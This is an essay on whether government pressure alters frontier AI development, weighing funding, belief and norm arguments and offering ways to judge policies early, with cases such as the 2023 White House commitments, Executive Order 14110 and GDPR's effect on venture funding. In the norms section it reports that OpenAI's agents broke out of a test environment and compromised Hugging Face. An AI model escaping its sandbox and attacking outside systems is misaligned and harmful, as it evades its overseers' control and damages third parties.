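# Does government pressure change the course of frontier AI development? Seven cases, and how to judge a policy before its effects show

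## What is claimed: how government pressure might change frontier development

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to try to influence these companies through inquiries, informal requests, lawsuits, fines, export orders and statutes. Government pressure means any such official act that makes it harder or more expensive for a developer to continue as before.

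If a government acts against one leading developer, the frontier models built over the next few years might arrive later, have better safeguards, or come from a different company or country. They might also be the same models that would have appeared anyway, and to show that the act had influence, one has to rule this out. People who follow the industry disagree about the effects, partly because they conflate several ways an official act could alter the trajectory of frontier development, meaning how fast capability grows, in which direction, under what safeguards and in whose hands.

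### From money to release

A developer has to pay for a frontier model long before it earns anything. Most of the money goes on computing power, meaning specialised chips in large data centers. *FTC investigates Big Tech's AI investments* (2024), a blog post from the time of an early US inquiry, put the cost of training a new model in the billions of dollars. It also noted that Microsoft had given OpenAI $13 billion in cash and computing credits, which no venture capital firm could match.

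Once the chips are in place, the developer runs pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Staff test it and usually begin using it inside the company, increasingly to do research and write code for its successor. Customers then get access, and their fees, together with new investment, pay for the next model.

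Development means training a model and using it inside the company, while deployment means giving outsiders access to it. A government that keeps a model off the market has stopped deployment, but the company may still be using that model to build the next one.

Officials can intervene at each stage. They can question the investments, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in 2024, or restrict the trade in chips. They can require permission before a large training run or before internal use, though such requirements so far exist mainly as proposals. They can hold back a release, or act against a product already on sale, as Italy's data-protection authority did when it blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023.

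### The funding argument

Much of the current debate goes back to Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. She counted three things as slowing: less progress overall, for instance because general funding declined; a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work; and a halt to some categories of work until researchers could be confident they were safe. According to a later forum post, *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, slowing AI became far more popular among people worried about these risks after Grace's essay.

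The funding argument appears in a short exchange beneath a link to her essay, in the thread that peterhartree opened as *Katja Grace* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that Grace had bundled together very different things. He preferred to reserve "slowing down AI" for a lower rate of improvement in peak or average capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them. Seo Sanghyeon replied that restraint on deployment would do exactly that, because it would reduce funding, and asked Brundage which link he rejected. Applied to government pressure, the full chain has five premises:

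1. Larger models need capital from outside the company.
2. Investors price regulatory risk, the chance that official action will reduce their return.
3. The act in question raises that risk.
4. No other capital fills the gap.
5. With less money, the developer scales up more slowly.

The need for outside capital is the easiest of these claims to accept. Economists have studied whether investors price in regulatory risk, using Europe's 2018 privacy law as a case. Government actions differ in whether they raise that risk. GZERO Media (2024) called the FTC's inquiry a warning shot even though the agency had not opened a formal investigation into any of the deals, so attention alone might in principle be enough to raise it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* argues that investigations can deter a whole industry, but only when the threat of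 enforcement is real.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests that investors are not easily deterred. As Karen Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the company warned in its filing that it might deploy models whose behavior it could not adequately verify, and it still went public at a valuation that she puts at $1.5 trillion. She takes this as a sign that the Trump administration has promised the industry impunity. Investors may also have seen a real regulatory risk and thought the expected return worth it, and the valuation alone does not show which explanation is right.

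The premise about replacement capital looks weakest. Bloomberg Government lists public markets, government money and public-private partnerships as ways to finance AI firms without the big technology companies, and Anthropic's listing has since opened the first of these. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht says foreign governments are counting on OpenAI, and argues that US policymakers would do their best to keep the company from faltering because a stock market crash is so politically damaging to any incumbent. If so, the same government that frightened investors may later reassure them.

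Brundage himself doubted how much revenue speeds up development. He wrote that computing had become cheaper mostly because of video games, general progress in semiconductors, and more ordinary AI products such as machine translation, rather than sales of the most powerful models. He also thought that hiring and better algorithms depended only loosely on revenue from the newest systems, and that Google seemed content to treat DeepMind as a long-term investment. He added several times that this could change, and it probably has, at least in part. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company like Google to fund them through lean years, so his reply is weaker evidence about 2026 than about 2022.

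Each of these premises can hold in part, and the overall effect is the product of the parts. In an invented example, an official act scares off a fifth of the outside money on offer, other sources replace half of the loss, and outside money pays for 70 percent of the developer's computing. The computing budget then falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7 percent. If that budget would otherwise have tripled every year, the cut sets the developer back by about 24 days. A lasting fall in the growth rate causes a much longer delay. If the budget grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, the developer needs almost five extra months to reach the level it would have had after two years.

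Twenty-four days is a small amount, but not zero. Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk habitually treat any finite disincentive as negligible next to the economic rewards, when real outcomes often depend on finite quantities. The funding argument is best read as a claim about the size of the effect.

When a developer cuts back after an official act, it can also be hard to tell whether the act frightened investors or the company was already short of cash. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money, even if the stated reason is safety.

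### The belief argument

Official acts might also matter through what they teach people to expect. This argument has four steps:

1. People in and around the industry act as if governments will never constrain AI companies.
2. One visible act shows that "never" is false.
3. People revise their expectations.
4. They then behave differently.

The 2026 Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* states the belief plainly. It says a few companies will make the most consequential decisions, because modern societies let innovations run for decades before they attempt cautious regulation, and it cites carbon dioxide, cigarettes and social media as examples. AI Now Institute (2025), a critic of the industry, argued that talk of an unstoppable race to human-level AI helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. If so, the belief partly sustains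 itself, and a visible exception could matter to other governments as well as to companies. After Italy blocked ChatGPT, a commenter in the forum thread *ChatGPT banned in Italy over privacy concerns* pointed out that the data-protection rules applied across the European Union, so other countries might follow.

By the autumn of 2026, there were also exceptions in the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models in June, after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. These cases refute the claim that government pressure never changes frontier development, but not the claims that it rarely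 does or that it doesn't when it matters.

Suppose an observer considers three kinds of government: one that never acts, one that acts only when it is easy, and one that also acts when it is hard. She gives them probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent. The government then takes an easy step. This rules out the first kind, but both of the others would have taken the step, so the odds between them stay at four to one and her probabilities become 80 and 20 percent. Her estimate that the government will act when it is hard has doubled. Now suppose the government reverses itself within weeks, and she thinks a quick reversal is twice as likely from a government that acts only when it is easy. The odds become eight to one, and her estimate falls to 11 percent, close to where it started.

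An observer who did not literally believe "never", and who began at 80 and 20, learns nothing from the easy step. The argument therefore has most force with people who did, and it is unclear how many there were. Many may have meant something closer to what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, that the United States can't pause because China won't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). An administration can hold that view and still order one company to withdraw one product for a few weeks.

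A change in what a developer expects also doesn't determine what it will do. A developer that comes to expect binding rules next year may prepare to meet them, but it may also hurry to finish its largest training runs first or spend more on lobbying.

### Norms and direct restriction

Grace's essay describes a third route, which she discusses at greater length than money. She argues that large numbers of people can come to behave alike without a treaty because they share information, imitate each other or fear disapproval. For example, almost nobody wears Victorian dress, though many people like how it looks. If people widely condemned AI progress, their disapproval would gradually affect job choices, company policies and national laws. On this argument, official attention speeds up the process. An engineer, corporate customer or recruit who sees a hearing or an investigation learns that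 respectable people regard some practice as a problem, and the practice becomes harder to defend at work.

Official attention can also have the opposite effect, making researchers take the danger less seriously. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how a major AI disaster would affect the field, argued that once there are laws about something, people stop reasoning about it morally and assume that whatever is legal is good. The commenter predicted that most machine-learning researchers would then treat the danger as one more bureaucratic step on the way to funding.

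Changed norms inside the industry often move politicians, which is the reverse of the causal order the norms argument needs. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him about the danger. Staff became willing to say such things publicly after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judges that the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. Changed norms among staff also don't settle what a company does. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, quote a report that some Anthropic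 employees had begun to ask whether the company should stop training better models, and that chief executive Dario Amodei shut the suggestion down.

Under direct restriction, the government bans an activity or sets conditions on it, and enforces the rule whether or not developers agree. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that take this approach. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee. Amodei's outline of 30 November is milder. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and possibly a waiting period of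 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar responded that just slowing down is not enough.

Both proposals apply to development itself, unlike an order to suspend public access. Rules on development are hard to enforce because a company can relocate or disguise AI work as some other use of the same chips, a problem also raised in the LessWrong thread. One participant replied that such evasion is costly and would slow research somewhat.

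### Whether policy can still act in time

In November 2026 the argument shifted from whether government action works to whether it can come soon enough. People worried about recursive self-improvement, when AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim and colleagues reported that some people expected it as early as the following summer. They also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, who put the chance of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within a year at about one third if development continued on its current path.

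Some people in the AI safety community concluded that legislation was hopeless. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom the newsletter also quotes, said they reasoned that laws and treaties take too long, so the only option left is to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily. She called that a terrible plan and thought they were wrong about how fast Congress can move. In *AI #195* that week, Zvi Mowshowitz also advised against giving up on government action.

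In the newsletter's lead essay, Hashim conceded that federal legislation within a few months looked unlikely. He acknowledged that the executive branch can move very quickly but thought it too capricious to rely on, so he put his hope in the states. A report commissioned by California's governor had just proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the proposal with the legislature from January.

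Wiblin counted the votes in Congress, where Democrats had won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. He thought supporters of an ordinary bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if no Democrat defected, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Congress could still hold hearings, attach provisions to the annual defence bill and pass popular measures such as stronger security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wiblin doubted that this would be enough. He wanted California to act in the meantime, and lawyers and researchers to draft good legislation now so that it would be ready when the next shocking incident occurred. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst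 harms* (2026) also predicted that progress would be difficult under a president who prefers "self-policing".

If superintelligence is six months away, the people who have given up have a point about statutes. But Christiano's figure leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer than a year, and a law passed during 2027 could matter then. Giving up makes sense only for someone who is much more confident than he is that superintelligence will come soon, or who thinks any law this Congress could pass would be useless even if it came in time.

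### The case against

Critics doubt that government pressure helps, even when it comes early. It may be futile, because companies resist, rules lapse, and a delay of a few years leaves the underlying danger unchanged. It may also favour incumbents. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Joanna Bryson (2023) interpreted OpenAI's call for regulation as a request for governments to help it keep its hold on the market. Or pressure may help foreign rivals, as Bessent objects. Grace had already addressed a version of this objection in 2022, that slowing American companies hands the lead to less careful ones elsewhere. The seven cases below provide evidence on these objections.

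Grace answers the objection about rivals with a small game, using numbers she stresses are made up. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed instead, and each player loses ten. Grace sets *p* at one half and finds that each player should copy the other. The same calculation works for any *p*. If the rival abstains, building yields 9 − 20*p* and abstaining yields zero, so building is better only if *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and abstaining yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 0.9. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the rival does. Bessent's remark amounts to a claim that China will build regardless. If he is right, American restraint is the worse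 choice at most levels of risk, but it may not be if Chinese policy responds to American policy.

### What counts as a win

A policy win is an official act that advances a stated aim. If the aim isn't stated, two people can disagree about whether the same act succeeded simply because they have different aims in mind. People in this debate have at least three aims: slower growth in capability, better safeguards, and public accountability, meaning that outsiders can find out what a company is doing and hold it responsible.

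An act can advance one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Compulsory outside audits would increase accountability and might improve safeguards without slowing training. An order that takes a model off the market may free more chips for research. A funding shock could slow a developer down and also lead it to cut its safety staff. The June restrictions may have led to some caution, but informal negotiation did little for accountability; legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite consider this sort of presidential regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. Some restraint also comes without an official order. In November, for example, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

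Brundage made a version of this point in 2022. He thought companies could do much more for safety without holding back deployment, because they were mainly short of good ideas and people to carry them out. Someone who wants better safeguards might agree and be content with that, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks capability is growing too fast for any safeguard.

Landes reports that US communities voted on roughly 45 local ballot measures about data centers in November 2026. About 33 ended in restrictions, mostly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those were wins for residents who wanted a quieter town and lower bills. Whether they slow frontier development depends on whether developers can build the same data centers elsewhere.

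## How to judge a policy before its effects can be seen

Communities that voted against data centers in November 2026 may wait years to learn whether developers built them somewhere else. People who support or oppose a policy usually have to decide whether to defend it, copy it or drop it while most of the evidence is still missing. In the meantime, it is tempting to treat whatever has already happened as an effect of the policy.

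An early judgement is more useful if the judge writes it down in a form that later events can contradict. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Name the aim, such as slower growth in capability, better safeguards or public accountability.
2. Write out the causal chain from the official act to that aim.
3. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the act.
4. List in advance what should be visible after one month, six months and two years if the policy works, and what should be visible if it doesn't.
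5. Update as evidence arrives.

A hypothetical rule might require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities and report the results before release, with the aim of improving safeguards. It would achieve that aim only if an agency enforced it, a developer ran a test it would otherwise have skipped, the test revealed a problem, and the developer fixed the problem as well as reporting it. If the developer already ran the same tests, the second condition would fail, and the rule would not improve safeguards even with full compliance.

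This makes the counterfactual the hardest step. Nobody can observe it, so anyone judging the policy has to estimate it from how the developer behaved before the government acted, how similar companies outside the rule's reach behave, or what the developer had already announced. Each of these can mislead. Companies outside the rule may copy those inside it, which makes the rule look weaker than it was. Developers also often miss their announced dates for reasons unrelated to government.

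A judge has to list what she expects before she sees the evidence, because almost anything can look like success to someone who hoped for it. One month is usually enough to see whether officials have started. After six months a developer has had time to move people or money, and within two years an election or a court case may have ended the policy. An item belongs on the list only if the judge thinks its likelihood depends on whether the policy will work. For example, a developer's statement welcoming the policy doesn't belong if the developer would publish it either way.

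### Cheap and expensive signs

A leading indicator is something observable that tends to precede the effect being studied. Developers produce many leading indicators, some much harder to fake than others.

A company's statements are the weakest early evidence that a policy is changing its behavior, because a chief executive can welcome regulation in public and still lobby against it. Published company policies are somewhat stronger evidence, because journalists and former employees can compare them with what the company later does, although the company usually keeps the right to rewrite them. Moving staff is stronger still, since researchers who switch to testing models are no longer training them. A developer that delays its schedule gives its rivals time to catch up, so it is less likely to do so just for show. Forgone revenue is the hardest to fake, because a company that withdraws a product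 its customers were paying for loses the money whatever its motives.

When a company gives up something valuable to change course, that shows the change is real, but not why the company made it. For example, a developer may postpone a release because a regulator asked it to, or because the model was not ready.

How far a sign should move the judge depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the sign if the policy works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the policy does not work. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

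odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In another invented example, the judge gives a new testing rule a 20 percent chance of improving safeguards, or odds of one to four. A developer then publishes a statement welcoming the rule. The judge thought this 90 percent likely if the rule works and 80 percent likely if it doesn't, so she multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two, 1.125, and her estimate rises to only 22 percent. Some months later the developer holds back a finished model for a quarter to run the required tests. She had thought this 30 percent likely if the rule works and 5 percent likely if it doesn't, a ratio of 6, so her estimate rises to 63 percent. If the developer had released the model on time, her estimate would have fallen only from 22 to 17 percent, because she thought a delay unlikely even if the rule works.

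She can multiply ratios like this only if each sign adds something new. If five companies sign a letter drafted by their trade association, their signatures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Political scientists use a related method, process tracing, to study single cases. They look within a sequence of events for evidence that a particular cause would leave. Some of that evidence must exist if the causal claim is true. For example, if officials deserve credit for a delayed release, the developer must have known what they wanted before it changed the date. If it settled on the new date before learning this, the claim fails. If it did know, the claim survives, but many false claims would survive the same test. Political scientists call this a hoop test because a claim must jump through the hoop to stay in contention.

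Other evidence is close to sufficient, such as an internal email in which a manager postpones the launch because a regulator has asked for more tests. This smoking-gun evidence has a very large likelihood ratio because it would hardly ever exist if the claim were false. Most true claims leave no such email, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the claim. Most of what outsiders see is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they have to weigh it piece by piece.

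### What share prices can show

For the funding argument, the natural early sign is what investors do. Economists measure this with an event study, which estimates the effect of news from the part of a price change that general market movements do not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The prediction is based on the share's past returns. It usually equals α + β × the market's return, where α is the share's typical return on a day when the market is flat and β is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, and on the day of an official announcement the market falls by 1 percent and the share by 4 percent. The predicted return is −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.8 percent. For a company worth $500 billion, that is a $14 billion loss that the market's fall does not explain.

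Shares also move for no visible reason. If this share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, a move of at least 2.8 points in either direction happens by chance on about one day in six. Researchers deal with this by averaging over many companies or many events. That is hard to do here because there are so few frontier developers and so few official acts against them.

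The larger difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the years in question. Investors set a private company's valuation when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year, and by then dozens of other things have happened to it. A publicly traded backer's share price helps little. If a stake in the developer makes up 5 percent of the backer's value, and an official act cuts the developer's value by a tenth, the backer's shares should fall by half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes event studies of that company possible once it has traded long enough to estimate its β.

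Even a clear abnormal return is only partial evidence of a policy's effect. It measures how much investors changed their expectations of future profits, so it understates the effect of an act they saw coming. It also provides little information about when the next model will arrive, and a rule that keeps smaller competitors out could raise an incumbent's share price.

### Expected delay

When the aim is to slow development, the judge can turn the causal chain into a rough forecast:

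expected delay = chance of enforcement × chance of survival × chance that it binds × months of delay if it binds

A measure survives if it stays in force long enough to have an effect, despite court challenges, elections, lobbying and attempts to repeal it. It binds if it requires something the developer would not have done anyway. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the probability of survival applies only to measures that officials enforce.

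In an invented example, officials have a 60 percent chance of enforcing a new rule. If enforced, the rule has a 50 percent chance of surviving, and if it survives, a 10 percent chance of binding. If it binds, it delays the next model by six months. The expected delay is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.18 months, or about five and a half days.

Because the formula is a product, a 10 percent relative improvement in any factor raises the expected delay by 10 percent, but some factors have more room to improve than others. Making enforcement certain would multiply the expected delay by 1.7, making survival certain would double it, and making it certain that the rule binds would multiply it by ten. With these numbers, the chance that the rule binds has the most room to improve, so an advocate who spends all her effort on protecting the rule from repeal is working on the wrong factor.

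The factors also affect each other. A rule that constrains companies gives them a reason to fight it. If a stricter version has a 50 percent chance of binding but only a 20 percent chance of surviving, its expected delay is 0.36 months, or eleven days, twice that of the milder rule. The stricter version has the longer expected delay as long as its chance of survival is above 10 percent.

An average delay of five or six days is also a poor description of what will happen. In the first case there is a 3 percent chance of a six-month delay and a 97 percent chance of none, so seeing no delay would hardly count against the forecast.

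### Mistaking early signs for results

Some people who have thought hard about evaluation would distrust this arithmetic. In 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, then at the Roosevelt Institute, wrote an influential article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review about how foundations should evaluate the campaigns they fund. They argued that politics is too erratic for the methods that work for job-training classes, and that evaluation is a craft that depends on trained judgement. They compared two American campaigns with similar strategies, one for health care reform, which became law in 2010, and one for a climate bill, which never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

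Looking back on the article with Schmitt in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared political campaigning to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which a polluter can count on an empty chamber nearly every day. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but chance mostly decides when it fires. He said this is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

Teles and Schmitt's most relevant warning here is about interim goals. Funders like plans with milestones, such as winning a state referendum or passing a modest first law. Teles and Schmitt point out that the referendum win may be a fluke, and that the law may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem just when the law's supporters are too tired to keep pushing. An early victory can also prompt opponents to organize. Reaching a milestone can therefore have a likelihood ratio below one, which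 means it should make the judge less confident that the final aim will be achieved.

This is a good argument against treating milestones as achievements, but a weaker one against writing forecasts down. The probabilities in the examples above are still subjective judgements, but putting numbers on them makes it harder for the judge to decide afterwards that she had expected whatever happened. *Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the same journal, supplements expert judgement with a framework that rates a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favorable timing.

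Some of the method's more useful parts also come from Teles and Schmitt, who wanted funders to use the longest feasible time horizon and ask whether a reform lasts. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulfur dioxide survived strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous when it passed, was gradually undone. They also recommended judging a portfolio of bets as a whole rather than any single bet. That suits a policy with a 3 percent chance of a large effect, which will almost always look like a failure even if backing it was sensible.

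### The White House commitments

Two American policies from 2023 are a good test of the method because enough time has passed to compare early expectations with what happened. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights, to share information about risks, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

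By November 2023, a careful judge could have seen that the commitments were unlikely to slow anything down, because their stated aims were safety, security and public trust. There was no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released. The companies had also chosen to sign, and a company that chooses its own obligations will tend to accept those it already meets or plans to meet. The judge should therefore have expected good performance where a promise was easy to keep or commercially useful, and poor performance elsewhere. The signatures were weak evidence that a company would change, since it had every reason to sign whether or not it meant to.

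The best evidence on what followed is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two of them scored every case independently and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole group discussed the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

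Some of the detailed results fit the judge's expectation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 percent, but half the companies met the indicators automatically because they did not make such models.

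Protection of model weights scored worst. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent and its results section 23 percent, apparently because Palantir's score is listed as 0 in one place and 100 in another. Either figure is weak evidence that companies neglected security, because the scores count only what companies disclose, and a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it. The 34 percent average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is stronger evidence of neglect. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to disclose it.

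None of these scores measures the effect of the commitments, because Wang and colleagues did not try to estimate what the companies would have done without them. The automated search that supplemented their own reading also covered anything since the beginning of 2023, so some points may reflect things companies did before they made the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

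A stronger test would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to similar companies that never signed. If signers improved more than the others, the commitments might deserve some credit. Without that comparison, someone who thought in 2023 that the commitments had a small chance of changing conduct has little reason to raise or lower that estimate much. The evidence also comes entirely from statements and published policies, the two kinds that are easiest for companies to produce.

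### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was at least partly compulsory. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. These companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that capacity would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

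The direct aim was accountability to the government. A company that filed its report could carry on training, so the order had almost no chance of delaying a model whatever happened to the other factors in the formula. A judge who wanted slower development could have said so in November 2023. One who wanted accountability might have written down something like this:

| After | If the order brings accountability | If it doesn't |
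|---|---|---|
| One month | The Commerce Department prepares its demand, and no company disputes its authority | Companies or members of Congress contest the use of a defence law |
| Six months | Developers have reported tests and training plans, and officials ask follow-up questions | The department misses its deadline, or companies send only what they already publish |
| Two years | Reporting rests on a regulation or statute, and someone can point to a decision that it changed | A new president has revoked the order, and nobody can name such a decision |

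She could also have seen that the order's weakest point was that a new president could revoke it without Congress, and an election was a year away. With no special insight into that election, she might have given the order an even chance of lasting two years.

Implementation went well at first. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. By July, agencies had finished on schedule every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In the autumn, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that developers had told it about their test results, training plans and computing clusters. The department had also proposed a regulation to make such reports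 quarterly.

That proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have placed only a light burden on companies. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the minimum threshold. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours of work a year across all new respondents, which is about eight weeks of one employee's time at each company if there were 15.

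President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Epoch AI estimates that none of the models it tracks that were released while the order was in force had used more than the threshold of 10^26 operations in training. The first to exceed it, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month after the revocation. But the reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, and much of Grok-3's training presumably took place while the order was in force.

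Someone who judged the order in July 2024 by counting completed tasks would have given it full marks, six months before it ended. The work had been done, and the January survey was a necessary step, since companies could hardly become accountable to a department that never asked them anything. But this progress gave almost no indication of whether the order would last. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether any report had changed a decision, because the department had to keep the companies' answers confidential.

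The order's revocation did not prove that the judge was right to give it an even chance, since an even chance is compatible with either outcome. By the end of 2024 she could have been more definite. After the election but before the revocation, Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the order was in peril because safety advocates had failed to protect it from partisan politics. He doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He argued that awareness would probably have grown anyway once AI caused some medium-sized harms, and that the early push had left behind an organized opposition. The summer of 2026 bears out his point about awareness, since OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face built support in Congress that years of reports had not. It is harder to know how much of the opposition would have formed without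 the early push.

Leicht suggested that safety advocates might have done better to focus on building institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which attracted less resistance than binding rules and could gain expertise before the next opportunity. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

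In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service says that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked 2023 order, though participation in the review is voluntary and the emphasis has moved from safety towards cybersecurity. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the 2023 order influenced the new one, because almost any government worried about what a new model can do would want to see it early. Drafts that reuse the old text, or statements from officials that they started from it, would be much stronger evidence.

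## Europe's privacy law and venture funding since 2018

Biden's reporting rules applied to at most about 15 companies, too few for a statistical test of how investors respond to regulation. Europe's privacy law applies to almost every business that handles information about people in the European Union (EU), and economists have studied its effect on investment since 2018. Their work is the best available test of one premise of the funding argument, that investors factor regulatory risk into what they pay for a stake in a company.

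The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see, correct and delete their data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

### Fewer deals

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman examined whether the law reduced venture capital investment in young European technology companies. They used deals from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, from January 2014 to April 2019, a period that includes more than two years before the law passed and almost a year after enforcement began. They compared the change in the EU with the change in the United States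 over the same period and attributed the difference to the law. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deals in both places would have followed parallel trends without the law.

According to the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021), the number of monthly deals made by EU ventures fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. The Data Catalyst Institute, a funder of the research, reported in *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth* that the average amount raised per deal also fell, by 33.8 percent. If the two estimates can be multiplied, European ventures raised about half of what they would otherwise have raised.

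These are relative falls, so the number of European deals may not have dropped. In a hypothetical example, the EU has 100 deals a month before and after the law, while the US goes from 100 to 135. By this method, European deals are 26 percent below the expected level, even though their number hasn't changed.

Deals fell most for young companies, by 34 percent at the early funding stage and by 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. Ventures that sold to consumers lost more deals than those that sold to other businesses, and their deals had already begun to fall between 2016 and 2018. Deals fell by about 31 percent for ventures that relied more heavily on data. This result passes a hoop test, because a privacy law that deterred investors should have deterred them most from companies that use a lot of data. But 31 percent is not far above the average, which suggests that ventures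 with less connection to data lost deals too.

The effect was largest in the first six months of enforcement, and only part of it lasted through the next six. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) extended the data to the end of 2019 and still found some of the effect. They did not measure it after that.

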